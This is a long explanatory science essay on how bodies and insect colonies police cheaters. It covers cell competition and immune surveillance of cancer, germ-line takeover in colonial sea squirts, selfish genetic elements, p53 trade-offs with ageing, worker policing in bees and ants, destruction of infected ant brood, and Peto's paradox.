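Some organs are lined with an epithelium, a layer of tightly connected cells that can expel abnormal ones. If one cell acquires an overactive version of *Ras*, a gene that promotes growth, its normal neighbours can push it out of the layer. Fantová and colleagues describe one way this happens, in which a receptor on the normal cells binds to a molecule on the mutant cell and structural proteins build up where the cells meet. The mutant cell's internal skeleton also changes, and the cell slides out of the layer and usually dies.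 Researchers have observed this in the intestines and pancreases of living mice.

Some tumour cells win this competition against their normal neighbours, but the immune system provides another check. Nearly all cells carry molecules called MHC class I on their surface, which display fragments of the proteins the cells are making. If a mutation changes one of these fragments, immune cells called killer T cells can recognise the cell and make it undergo apoptosis.

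A T cell can detect a change in a single amino acid, one of the building blocks of a protein (De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena, 2025, *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*). A cell could avoid T cells by not displaying any protein fragments, but other immune cells, called natural killer cells, attack cells that lack the usual MHC molecules.

People who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant develop more cancers than other people, so the immune system seems to prevent some. But viruses cause many of the extra cancers, which makes it harder to tell how often immune cells remove ordinary mutant cells.

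### Sea squirts that take over each other's germ line

Immune systems also keep out cells from other bodies. The danger of admitting them is easiest to see in *Botryllus schlosseri*, a sea squirt that lives in colonies. *The Fetal Allograft Revisited* describes colonies of up to a thousand genetically identical individuals, each 1 to 1.5 millimetres long, that share a system of blood vessels.

When two colonies grow into contact, the tips of their blood vessels either fuse, giving the colonies a common blood supply, or become inflamed and form a scar that keeps the colonies apart. A single region of DNA, called *fuhc*, determines which happens. Each colony inherits two versions of it, and colonies fuse if they share at least one version.

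Most populations have more than 300 versions. If all 300 were equally common, two unrelated colonies with two different versions each would have only about a 1.3% chance of sharing at least one. Two full siblings whose parents had four different versions between them would have a 75% chance. The rule therefore allows close relatives to fuse and prevents nearly all unrelated colonies from doing so.

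Fusing with a stranger is dangerous because *Botryllus* germ cells remain mobile throughout life. A colony replaces all its individuals every week, and the germ cells travel through the blood to the new ones. After a fusion, they can also enter the partner's body, where they compete with its own germ cells to produce eggs and sperm. If they produce all the eggs and sperm, the partner still feeds and maintains itself but produces only the other colony's offspring.

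Fentress and De Tomaso placed pieces of different colonies side by side and let them fuse. They waited at least six weekly cycles, then used genetic markers to tell which colony had produced the sperm. In 15% of the pairs that could fuse, one colony had completely replaced the other's germ cells. The same colony won each time they repeated a pairing, and its germ cells moved faster and in larger clusters than the loser's. A takeover can last for years after researchers separate the two colonies.

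*Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes colonies that spent only a few days together and still produced some of their former partner's offspring for 15 weekly generations. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* reports that when one colony absorbs another's body, the absorbed colony's germ cells sometimes survive and take over the surviving colony's reproductive organs.

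De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena think this threat explains why *fuhc* has become so varied. A colony with a rare version seldom fuses with strangers, so its germ line is safer, and selection favours rare versions until they become common. Losing is certainly harmful enough to drive this selection, since a colony with no germ cells of its own leaves no offspring.

### Cheating inside the genome

Genes can cheat when a body makes eggs and sperm. The fair cell division that Frank described normally gives each of a chromosome's two copies a 50% chance of entering an egg or sperm, but some genes get around such safeguards. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) uses its title term for any stretch of DNA that promotes its own inheritance to the detriment of other genes, whether or not it harms the organism.

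In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh explained why organisms seem well adapted despite selfish genetic elements. A selfish element that harms the body also reduces the transmission of almost all the body's other genes. Selection therefore favours mutations that suppress the element, and these can arise in any of those other genes, which greatly outnumber it. Leigh called this the "parliament of genes".

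Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, examined this idea mathematically. In their model, a selfish element alters some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of its sons to daughters. This reduces the organism's number of offspring by a fraction *c*, but the element gets into (1 + *t*)/2 of the offspring instead of half. It spreads if

(1 − *c*)(1 + *t*) > 1

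Suppose an element gets into 60% of a carrier's offspring (*t* = 0.2) but reduces their number by 10% (*c* = 0.1). For every offspring that an animal without the element has, a carrier has 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 inherit the element. The figure for an ordinary gene is 0.5, so the element spreads.

The other genes lose 10% and gain nothing. A gene that suppresses the element will spread if it reduces the number of offspring by less than that, for example by 1%. That suppressor would not spread against an element that reduced offspring by only 0.5%, but an element that mild hardly affects the organism. Scott and West expect suppression to reduce offspring only slightly. In fruit flies, for example, one suppressor destroys the messenger molecules that a selfish element needs.

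Mild elements also tend to become stronger. A version that alters the trait more strongly usually gets into more offspring and replaces the weaker version. This continues until the element does enough harm for suppressors to spread.

A suppressor still has to arise by mutation, and the element does damage in the meantime. The amount of damage depends mainly on *θ*, the fraction of the genome that would benefit from altering the trait in the same direction. If selfish elements and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion of the trait over time is roughly *θ*/(1 − *θ*) times the distortion an unsuppressed element would cause.

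In women, only the genes on the X chromosomes and those outside the cell nucleus would benefit from more daughters. They make up about 4% of the genome, so the average distortion would be about 4% of the maximum. For the genes on a fruit fly's Y chromosome, which would benefit from more sons, the average distortion would be only 0.1% of the maximum.

The model covers elements that gain by altering a trait. Others gain by damaging competitors directly, such as a fruit-fly element that disrupts the development of sperm that don't carry it. The other genes do not always suppress selfish elements, and *Ancient gene drives* notes that some have remained in natural populations, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

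### The price of suppression

Killing cells or stopping them from dividing prevents cancer, but a body also needs new cells to repair itself. Tyner and colleagues found evidence of this trade-off by accident. While trying to introduce a small mutation into the mouse p53 gene, they produced a mouse in which one copy had lost its first half. The remaining fragment seemed to make the p53 from the normal copy more active.

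Only 2 of the 35 mutant mice (6%) developed tumours, compared with more than 45% of their normal littermates. But the mutants died earlier, with a median lifespan of 96 weeks instead of 118. The longest-lived mutant reached 136 weeks, while the longest-lived normal mouse reached 164. By 18 months nearly all the mutants had lost weight and developed hunched backs. Their bones thinned, their wounds healed slowly, and by two years their livers, kidneys and spleens were 25–40% lighter than in youth or in normal mice of the same age. These organs contained fewer cells, which fits the idea that excess p53 activity prevented the body from replacing the cells it lost.

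The experiment has weaknesses. The accident also deleted a neighbouring gene, and Tyner and colleagues could not detect the p53 fragment in the animals' tissues. Guest, Ilic and colleagues (2015), in *Survival of irradiated recipient mice after transplantation of bone marrow*, bred the same mutants and found nearly the same lifespans as Tyner's team had, but their mice were about twice as heavy and did not become thin or hunched. They suggest that differences elsewhere in the genome may explain this. The early deaths are therefore better established than the early ageing. Still, another strain, with a different shortened p53 that was constantly active, also had fewer cancers, aged early and died young.

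Extra p53 does not have these effects if the body can still control it. Carrasco-Garcia and colleagues write that mice with an extra complete copy of the gene were more resistant to cancer and had normal lifespans. Mice with extra copies of both *p53* and *Arf* lived longer than normal, and LabOnline's *Arf, Arf for super-p53* reports a 16% increase in median lifespan. The harm seems to come mainly from p53 that is active when there is no damage.

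Some evidence still points to a trade-off between preventing cancer and delaying ageing at natural levels of p53 activity. *The Guardian of the Genome Revisited* reports that mice with a weaker human variant of p53 had a higher risk of cancer but aged later. *The Changes in the p53 Protein across the Animal Kingdom* links a rare mutation in the human MDM2 gene to unusually stable p53 and premature ageing.

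The limit on telomeres also has a drawback. *Telomeres in cancer and ageing* reports that extra telomerase increased median lifespan by 9% in mice with an additional copy of *p53*, and by 26% in mice that also had extra copies of two other tumour-suppressing genes. Telomerase can help cancer cells keep dividing, so these mice may have benefited because their other defences against cancer were unusually strong.

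Immune surveillance can harm healthy cells directly. T cells build their receptors by recombining pieces of genes at random, so some receptors bind to the body's own normal proteins. The thymus eliminates most of the T cells that react strongly to these proteins, but some escape and cause *autoimmune disease*. In type 1 diabetes, for example, T cells destroy the cells in the pancreas that make insulin.

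Eliminating more of these T cells would reduce the risk but make cancer harder to detect, because a mutant protein may differ from the normal one by a single amino acid. Conversely, cancer drugs that remove restraints on T cells can shrink tumours, but they often cause the immune system to attack healthy organs as well.

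## How do insect colonies police and expel their members?

The cells of a body are genetically almost identical, but most workers in a honeybee colony are only half-sisters. Workers destroy one another's eggs and control which larvae can grow into queens. Colonies also kill or expel some members that have not cheated, including male bees and sick brood.

### The arithmetic of worker policing

A worker honeybee has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a brother. Whether she gains by destroying another worker's egg depends on her relatedness to that worker's son. That relatedness depends on *k*, the queen's effective number of mates, which is lower than the actual number if some males father more workers than others.

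1. A male bee has only one set of chromosomes, so all his daughters inherit the same genes from him. Workers with the same father therefore have a relatedness of 0.75. Workers with different fathers share only genes from their mother, and their relatedness is 0.25.
2. A fraction 1/*k* of a worker's sisters have the same father as she does. Her average relatedness to her sisters is 0.75/*k* + 0.25(1 − 1/*k*), which simplifies to 1/4 + 1/(2*k*).
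3. A sister passes half her genes to a son, so a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is half of this, or 1/8 + 1/(4*k*).

Biologists call these figures *life-for-life* relatedness, because they allow for the fact that a male carries half as many genes as a female.

| Queen's effective mates | Own son | Brother | Another worker's son | Effect of replacing another worker's son with a brother |
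|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Loss of 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.146 | Gain of 0.104 |

On kinship grounds, selection favours destroying other workers' eggs only if 1/8 + 1/(4*k*) is less than 1/4, so *k* must be greater than 2. But a worker is more closely related to her own son than to any other male, whatever the value of *k*. In a honeybee colony, selection therefore favours a worker that lays eggs herself and destroys everyone else's. The calculation assumes that a worker's son takes no more of the colony's resources to produce than a queen's son.

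### What happens to worker-laid eggs

Ratnieks and Visscher expected to find policing in honeybee colonies because the queens mate with 10 to 20 males. They compared how long worker-laid and queen-laid male eggs survived among workers. Across 24 trials in 20 colonies, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) remained after 24 hours, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%) (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006, *Enforced altruism in insect societies*).

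More than half the queen's eggs also disappeared, so policing has to be measured by comparing how often the two kinds of egg survived. A worker's egg was about 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen's egg, which makes policing 98.5% effective. Later trials that lasted three days, the time a honeybee egg takes to hatch, gave 97.7%. Comparing the share of workers' sons among male eggs with their share among adult males gives 98.4%. Policing has to happen before the eggs hatch, because workers treat both kinds of offspring alike after that.

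Christian Pirk and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2004, that workers were only clearing away eggs that would never have hatched. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, reject this because honeybee workers do not remove dead eggs that the queen has laid. Colonies that have lost their queen also usually rear a large batch of workers' sons, so most worker-laid eggs must be viable.

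### Enforced altruism

Policing could also explain why so few workers try to lay. If other workers destroy nearly all her eggs, a worker that lays gives up time she could have spent raising relatives and gets almost nothing for it. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this idea with data on honeybees and nine species of wasp. They measured policing by how much less often workers' eggs survived than queens' eggs, and counted a worker as reproductive if she had an egg at least half the size of a mature one. Seven of the ten species were:

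| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Reproductive workers, queen present | Reproductive workers, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 88% | 11.9% | 12% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
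| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

Fewer workers were reproductive in species with more effective policing (a very strong correlation of −0.94). In colonies with a queen, more workers were reproductive in species where workers were more closely related, the opposite of what we would expect if kinship alone restrained them. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, species with higher relatedness did have fewer reproductive workers. Kinship therefore seems to restrain workers, but policing makes its effect hard to see.

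Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many workers should lay if nobody polices. Suppose *e* workers lay eggs and *w* do the work. Another worker that starts laying replaces some of the colony's males with her own sons, but the colony also loses her labour and rears fewer young. These effects balance when

*e*/(*e* + *w*) = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

where *r* is the relatedness among workers. (The formula applies to large colonies in which workers produce most of the males. Males then contribute more to future generations, which raises a worker's life-for-life relatedness to her son from 0.5 to 1.) With a queen that has mated once, *r* is 0.75 and 14% of workers should lay. In honeybees *r* is about 0.3, and the figure is 54%.

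In honeybee colonies without a queen, about 40% of workers lay eggs, not far from the prediction. In colonies with a queen, between 0.01% and 0.1% do. Kinship can explain why about half the workers work instead of laying, but not why almost all of them do. Wenseleers and Ratnieks therefore call the workers' behaviour *enforced altruism*. It is altruism because a worker has fewer offspring and others benefit, and enforced because policing has removed most of what she could gain by laying.

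Policing makes genes for egg-laying by workers less successful, so over many generations fewer workers activate their ovaries. This can happen without a worker fearing punishment or learning from the loss of her eggs. In some ants the effect is more immediate, because nestmates attack a laying worker and her ovaries shrink.

Ten species is a small sample, and nine of them are wasps from one family, although the result held when Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for how closely related the species were. The comparison with queenless colonies is also imperfect, because losing the queen ends policing but also removes her chemical signals and leaves workers with no more of her eggs to raise. The close match between policing and laying is still good evidence that policing reduces attempts to cheat as well as the number that succeed.

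### Relatedness or efficiency?

Policing could also evolve because it makes the colony more productive. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, point out that laying workers spend time fighting and producing eggs instead of gathering food or feeding young. They may also lay more male eggs than the colony can rear, or replace the queen's female eggs with their own male ones. If these losses are large enough, a worker gains by destroying other workers' eggs even if she is more closely related to those workers' sons than to the queen's sons.

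Hammond and Keller tested whether relatedness affects how many males are workers' sons in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 43 of them, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so kinship gave them no reason to police. Yet workers produced less than 10% of the males in 30 of those 43. Across all the species, relatedness had no significant effect, although the study could have missed a small one.

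Comparisons within species also gave mixed results. In Saxon wasps, workers policed only in colonies whose queen had mated with several males, as the relatedness explanation predicts, but four ant species did not fit the prediction.

A larger analysis by Ratnieks and Wenseleers did find an effect. Across 90 species, workers' sons averaged 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% where the reverse was true. Relatedness evidently matters, but it leaves many cases unexplained. For example, workers also police in some species whose queens usually mate once, including the European hornet.

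Workers in these species may have another reason to kill male eggs. If their mother has mated once, the workers are related by 0.75 to their sisters and only 0.25 to their brothers, so they gain if the colony raises more females. Killing males as eggs wastes little food. Queens also policed in six of the ten species that Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared. A queen is twice as closely related to her sons as to her grandsons, however many males she has mated with.

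In the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers in new colonies leave worker-laid eggs alone and begin policing only once the colony is large, according to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*. Neither relatedness nor efficiency easily explains this change. Relatedness stays the same as the colony grows, and the efficiency explanation predicts policing from the start, because laying workers would do the most damage in a new colony. Policing may be absent early on because workers in new colonies do not seem to reproduce, which would leave little to police.

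### Policing among clones

Both explanations predict policing in honeybees, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, allows researchers to study policing where differences in relatedness create almost no conflict among workers. It has no queens, and its workers produce daughters from unfertilised eggs. *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant* (Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues, 2013), which uses the species' former name, *Cerapachys biroi*, puts the average relatedness within a colony at 0.99.

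The ants reproduce in a fixed cycle. For about 18 days they stay in the nest and lay eggs. When the eggs hatch, the adults' ovaries shrink, and for about 16 days the ants raid other ants' nests to feed the larvae. Once the larvae become pupae, the cycle starts again.

Sometimes several ants drag a nestmate out of the nest, hold her by the legs, and bite and sting her, often until she dies. These attacks can take days. Teseo and colleagues watched 11 colonies for 13 months and dissected 201 of the victims. More than 92% belonged to an unusually fertile type that makes up only about 5% of a colony, while most of the attackers belonged to the less fertile type.

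About 85% of the attacks happened while the colony was feeding larvae, when no ant should be reproducing. The victims' ovaries were as active as those of ordinary layers during the egg-laying phase. Teseo and colleagues removed larvae from some groups of ants and later gave larvae to some of these groups. Ants activated their ovaries when they had no larvae, and the presence of larvae suppressed ovary activity. The victims had evidently failed to respond to the signal that stopped the other ants from reproducing.

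That signal is at least partly chemical. In 2026, *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect* identified a compound that only larvae make and that stops adults from laying. Earlier experiments had shown that larvae act by suppressing an insulin-like hormone, and that artificially raising its level makes adults reproduce even when larvae are present.

In eight colonies, victims, attackers and other fertile ants were identical at every genetic marker that Teseo and colleagues tested, so the victims were not outsiders exploiting the colony. Between about 0.1% and 0.9% of ants come under attack, which is probably too many for new mutations to explain. Teseo and colleagues suggest that most victims instead differ in how active their genes are.

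Frank's model does not predict policing at a relatedness of 0.99, because it assumes the damage comes from selfishness, which clones do not evolve. Here the damage comes from malfunctioning ants. If these ants kept laying while larvae were present, the colony would have young of every age at once and the cycle would break down. Teseo and colleagues did not measure how much this would reduce a colony's output. They argue that it must be harmful, because ants that laid continuously could produce more eggs, yet colonies of such ants have not replaced those that follow the cycle.

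Attackers may recognise victims by the waxy chemicals on their bodies, which differed from those of every other group. Active ovaries are not enough to provoke an attack, according to a follow-up study, *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing in experimental colonies* (2013). In Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows* (2013), Daniel Kronauer compares the attacks to the immune system's removal of cancer cells, which also keep reproducing despite signals to stop. The comparison is imperfect because cancer cells carry mutations and pass them to their descendants, while most of the attacked ants probably do not.

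*Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* (Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues, 2003) had earlier reported policing among clones in *Platythyrea punctata*, but that case turned out to be less clear. Biologists later found that colonies of this species often merge and so contain more than one clone, and that policing is more common in mixed colonies. Even in the raider ant, policing may have begun in a sexually reproducing ancestor with genetic conflicts to suppress, but its main function now seems to be keeping the colony's cycle intact.

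### Who becomes a queen?

Destroying eggs stops workers from producing males, but a female honeybee could gain much more by becoming a queen. Almost any female larva could develop into one, and she would be more closely related to her own offspring than to her sister's. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that a larva free to choose should become a queen with a probability of

(1 − *r*<sub>f</sub>)/(1 + *r*<sub>m</sub>)

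where *r*<sub>f</sub> is her relatedness to the females the colony rears and *r*<sub>m</sub> her relatedness to the males. In honeybees these are about 0.3 and 0.25, which gives 0.7/1.25, or 56%. The actual figure is about 0.01%. A colony needs only a few new queens a year, because each has to leave with thousands of workers to start another colony.

Honeybee larvae cannot choose whether to become queens or workers, because adult workers control their food. Workers rear future queens in large, specially built cells and feed them royal jelly, a rich secretion from glands in the workers' heads. Larvae in ordinary cells get too little food to become queens, so they develop into workers. Because larvae cannot cheat by making themselves queens, the colony does not waste food on surplus queens that it would have to kill.

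In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, adults cannot use food to control whether a larva becomes a queen or a worker, because queens are no bigger than workers and both develop in identical sealed cells. Since the queens mate once, the formula predicts that 20% of females should become queens, and up to 20% do. Nearly all of these queens are useless to the colony because they cannot work or found a nest alone, and the workers soon kill them.

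Even when workers control how larvae are fed, they don't fully control which ones become queens. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, workers build larger cells for queens, but about 0.6% of the females in ordinary cells develop into miniature queens. These make up 86% of the queens reared but head only 22% of colonies. Their low success helps explain why so few larvae develop this way.

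### Removing members that have not cheated

When honeybees police a worker that lays eggs, they usually destroy only the egg, and she can go back to work. The members that die or are expelled are more often ones that have not cheated, such as sick workers. A laying worker gains by cheating, so selection favours workers that can avoid being caught. A sick worker has no such gain, and if she is unlikely to recover and could infect her relatives, her inclusive fitness may be higher if she leaves or dies.

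Honeybee workers expel drones, the colony's males, even though drones are neither cheats nor a source of infection. Drones do not gather food or defend the nest, and their only role is to mate with young queens from other colonies. Towards the end of the mating season, or when food runs short, workers stop feeding them and drag them outside, where they starve or die of cold. Colonies without a queen often keep their drones for longer. Once a drone has little chance of mating, he is no longer worth the food he eats. His interests differ from the workers' because he can leave descendants only by mating, but he cannot sting or feed himself for long.

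Sick adult ants often leave the nest when close to death, which protects their nestmates from infection. Leaving is not always altruistic, though. Pull, Ugelvig and colleagues (2018) note in *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* that some fungi specialising in ants make their hosts leave. This may help the fungus, because healthy ants might otherwise destroy it before it spreads.

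### How ants destroy infected brood

Ant pupae, the young ants in cocoons, cannot leave the nest. Pull and colleagues exposed pupae of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* to spores of *Metarhizium brunneum*, a common soil fungus. The spores enter the body within about two days, and the fungus then grows inside without infecting other ants. After the host dies, the fungus breaks through its skin and releases millions of new spores.

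At first the workers try to save the pupa by licking off the spores and applying a little of their own antimicrobial poison, which is mostly formic acid. If this fails and the fungus gets inside, they switch to killing the pupa, which Pull and colleagues call *destructive disinfection*:

1. They pull the pupa out of its cocoon, usually while it is still alive and before the fungus can spread.
2. They bite holes in its skin and remove its limbs.
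3. They spray it with poison about 13 times a day, compared with roughly once every 28 hours while they are still caring for it.

Pull and colleagues tested which steps mattered by performing them by hand with forceps, scissors and synthetic poison. The treatment worked well only when they removed the cocoon, pierced the skin and applied the poison, because the cocoon repels the poison and an intact skin keeps it away from the fungus inside. Groups of eight ants given five days to treat a pupa prevented 95% of infections from producing spores.

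In another experiment, groups of five ants lived with either a pupa that was releasing spores or one that other ants had disinfected. The spores killed 42% of the ants in the first set of groups, and the dead ants' bodies put the survivors at risk. No ant caught the disease from a disinfected pupa.

The ants were mostly accurate in choosing which pupae to kill. When Pull and colleagues took opened pupae away before the ants could kill them, 85% later produced spores, so the ants may have been about to kill some that would have survived. Of the exposed pupae the ants had not opened, 25% also produced spores. The ants might have found more of these with extra time, since the fungus takes days to become infectious.

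### Pupae that signal for their own destruction

Workers find infected pupae by smell. Washing off most of the chemicals on a pupa's surface made ants 72% less likely to open its cocoon. A change in smell could be a side effect of illness, so Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, tested whether the pupae were actively signalling.

Researchers kept infected and healthy pupae either alone or with two workers. They had fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon, which let them distinguish the chemicals a pupa made from those the workers had rubbed onto it. Infected worker pupae produced more of two waxy scent compounds, but only when workers were present. Their immune genes became more active with or without workers, so the change in scent was not just a by-product of the immune response.

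Dawson and colleagues coated healthy pupae with chemicals from either signalling or non-signalling pupae. Workers opened more cocoons in the group coated with chemicals from signalling pupae. This difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in a one-sided test for worker pupae, but it was clearer for queen pupae. Together with the effect of company, these results are reasonable evidence that the pupae produce a signal that leads to their own death.

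Hamilton's rule can explain why an infected worker pupa would signal that it is sick and die early. It will probably never reproduce, so it loses little by dying, and its death protects a nest full of relatives that share its genes. This reasoning applies less easily to a queen pupa, which could have thousands of offspring if it recovered. Dawson and colleagues gave queen pupae about ten times as many spores as worker pupae and found no evidence that the queen pupae signalled.

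Infected queen pupae did not signal, but they were bringing the infection under control, so they don't seem to have been cheating by hiding an illness that put the whole colony at risk. The amount of fungus kept rising in worker pupae, while in queen pupae it peaked and then fell almost threefold. Healthy queen pupae also had 35% higher activity than worker pupae in the immune genes that Dawson and colleagues measured. They expect queen pupae to signal too if an infection overwhelms them, but no queen pupa's infection reached that point in the experiment.

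## How do bodies and colonies break down?

Bodies and colonies break down when a part gets past their safeguards, or when it no longer gains from cooperating. In a body, the usual result is cancer. In insect colonies, some workers lay eggs that escape policing, some lineages live off the work of others, and outsiders sometimes take over the nest.

### Natural selection inside the body

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit the differences, and that some differences lead to more offspring. A body's cells meet these conditions because they acquire mutations, pass them to their daughter cells, and sometimes divide more or survive longer as a result. Biologists call this *somatic evolution*. In 1976, the cancer researcher Peter Nowell described tumours as cell lineages that evolve this way, with new mutations repeatedly producing more aggressive cells.

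Mutant cells spread long before a tumour appears. In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018) examined 844 small samples of oesophageal lining from nine dead organ donors aged 20 to 75. None of the donors had known oesophageal disease, and the tissue looked normal under the microscope. The researchers sequenced 74 cancer genes in each sample and mapped the *clones*, groups of cells descended from one mutant cell.

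To tell selection from chance, the researchers compared mutations that change a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged. Mutations that don't change the protein rarely affect the cell, so their frequency indicates how many mutations would spread to a detectable number of cells by chance. In 14 genes, protein-changing mutations were much more common than chance would predict. At least 11 of those genes are known to drive squamous cell carcinoma, the main cancer of the upper and middle oesophagus.

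The most successful clones had mutations in *NOTCH1*, a gene involved in how cells mature. These clones made up 1–6% of the tissue in the three donors under 40 and about 30–80% in five of the six older donors.

A dividing cell in this tissue is equally likely to produce daughters that keep dividing and daughters that mature, move to the surface and fall off. A mutation that makes dividing daughters more likely lets a clone spread sideways until it meets other clones that compete equally well. These mutant cells cheat on the division of labour, one of the foundations of multicellularity.

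How well a mutant clone spreads in normal tissue is a poor guide to whether it will become cancerous. *NOTCH1* mutations occur in only about 10% of squamous cancers of the oesophagus, but in a larger share of the normal tissue of most older donors. More than 90% of these cancers have a mutation in the p53 gene, which Martincorena and colleagues found in only 5–10% of normal cells on average. Their study had nine donors, too few to explain the large differences between individuals.

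### Mutant clones that remove tumours

Some mutant clones may even protect against cancer. Colom, Herms and colleagues (2021), in *Precancer*, gave mice drinking water containing a mutation-causing chemical found in tobacco smoke. Ten days after the treatment ended, each mouse had hundreds of microscopic tumours in its oesophagus, some with only about 20 cells. After a year, each mouse had about one.

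The researchers first ruled out the familiar safeguards as the cause of the tumours' disappearance. The tumour cells were not destroying themselves or dividing abnormally, and tumours disappeared just as often in mice that lacked the usual immune response to them. The remaining possible cause was the mutant clones around the tumours.

Colom and colleagues tested whether competition from cells in the surrounding normal tissue removes tumours in mice. In some mice, they switched on a mutation that made cells in the normal tissue highly competitive, and tumours disappeared faster. In others, a drug that blocked Notch signalling throughout the tissue removed the advantage that *Notch1* mutants had over the tumours, and more tumours survived. Images suggested that growing clones push small tumours out of the tissue.

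More than 98% of the tumours that lasted a year had mutations in *Notch1* or another gene, *Atp2a2*, so they had probably survived by becoming as competitive as their neighbours. However, *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* found that *Notch1* mutations impair tumour growth, even though they help clones spread.

These clones resemble the selfish punishers in Eldakar and Wilson's model, which cheat but also limit other cheaters. But the protection is a side effect of competition for space, and a clone with a p53 mutation can also win that competition. Nobody knows whether mutant clones remove early tumours in people.

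### How tumours get past the body's safeguards

A tumour that escapes control by neighbouring cells still has to survive apoptosis and the immune system. Many tumours have lost working p53. Others have a normal p53 gene but make too much MDM2, the protein that marks p53 for destruction.

Tumours can also block apoptosis at a later step. In most cases of follicular lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells, an exchange of pieces between two chromosomes makes the cells overproduce a protein called BCL-2. This protein stops the mitochondria from leaking the proteins that activate caspases. The cells accumulate mainly because they fail to die, and most do not divide unusually fast.

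The immune system selects for tumour cells that it cannot recognise. Killer T cells destroy tumour cells that display abnormal protein fragments, which leaves the others to multiply. Some survivors no longer make the abnormal protein, while others have lost some of the MHC molecules that display its fragments. Many tumours also carry PD-L1, a surface protein that healthy cells use to restrain T cells during inflammation. Several cancer drugs release T cells from this restraint by blocking PD-L1 or its receptor.

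Tumours also depend on normal cells. The surviving tumours in Colom's mice had new blood vessels beneath them and white blood cells inside. When tumour cells run short of oxygen, they release a signal called VEGF, which makes blood vessels grow towards them, as it does in injured tissue. Other signals attract macrophages, immune cells that help repair wounds and often help tumours grow and spread. Tumours can also attract regulatory T cells, which normally prevent autoimmune disease but in tumours restrain the killer T cells.

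The recruited cells usually have no cancer mutations and respond to the signals much as they would elsewhere. In 1986, the pathologist Harold Dvorak described tumours as wounds that do not heal.

### Peto's paradox

If every cell has some chance of becoming cancerous, animals with more cells should get more cancer. Within a species they do. Taller people have a higher risk than shorter people, and large dogs a higher risk than small ones. But in the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that this pattern does not hold across species. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet they do not get vastly more cancer.

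Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, sets out a rough calculation of what we should expect. Many cancers need five or six mutations, and their frequency rises with about the sixth power of age. A species' expected risk is then roughly

*K* ≈ *Dt*<sup>6</sup>

where *D* is its body size and *t* its maximum lifespan. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a rock hyrax, a small relative, and lives about three times as long. The longer life multiplies the risk by about 1,000, so elephants should be more than a million times as prone to cancer. (Lynch gives 13 million, apparently because of a misplaced digit in the ratio of their weights.) In fact about 4.5% of both species get cancer. The obvious explanation is that elephants evolved better defences as they grew larger.

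Elephants may resist cancer partly because they have extra copies of *TP53*, the gene for the protein p53. Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body*, found 20 copies in African elephants. One is the ordinary gene, and the other 19 are *retrogenes*, which descend from messenger RNA that a cell copied back into its DNA. The number of copies rose as the elephants' ancestors became larger. Elephant cells are unusually likely to undergo apoptosis, or programmed cell death, after DNA damage, and adding elephant retrogenes to other species' cells made those cells more sensitive to damage too.

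The evidence for this textbook example of how large animals avoid cancer is weaker than it looks. In *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, Nunney (2022) argues that the retrogene was broken before it multiplied. It coded for only 157 of p53's 390 amino acids, and 14 of the 19 copies now code for 88 or fewer. Nunney found no convincing sign of selection on the copies, and their number fits what chance duplication would produce.

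Nunney also calculated that an elephant needs the equivalent of only one or two extra tumour-suppressing genes to keep its cancer risk as low as a hyrax's. One or a few of the retrogenes could therefore be useful even if most are not. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* supports this by showing that a single retrogene can trigger cell death.

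Bowhead whales, which can weigh more than 80,000 kg and live for more than 200 years, have a different defence. In *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale*, Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues found that the whale's connective-tissue cells needed only four genetic changes to become cancerous, while human ones needed five. They had expected the whale cells to need more than human cells.

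Whale cells acquire fewer mutations. They repaired breaks across both strands of DNA more often and more accurately than human, cow or mouse cells. They also contained large amounts of the protein CIRBP, and the whale version improved DNA repair in human cells. The experiments used connective-tissue cells, but most human cancers start in the linings of organs, where the number of changes needed to make a cell cancerous could differ.

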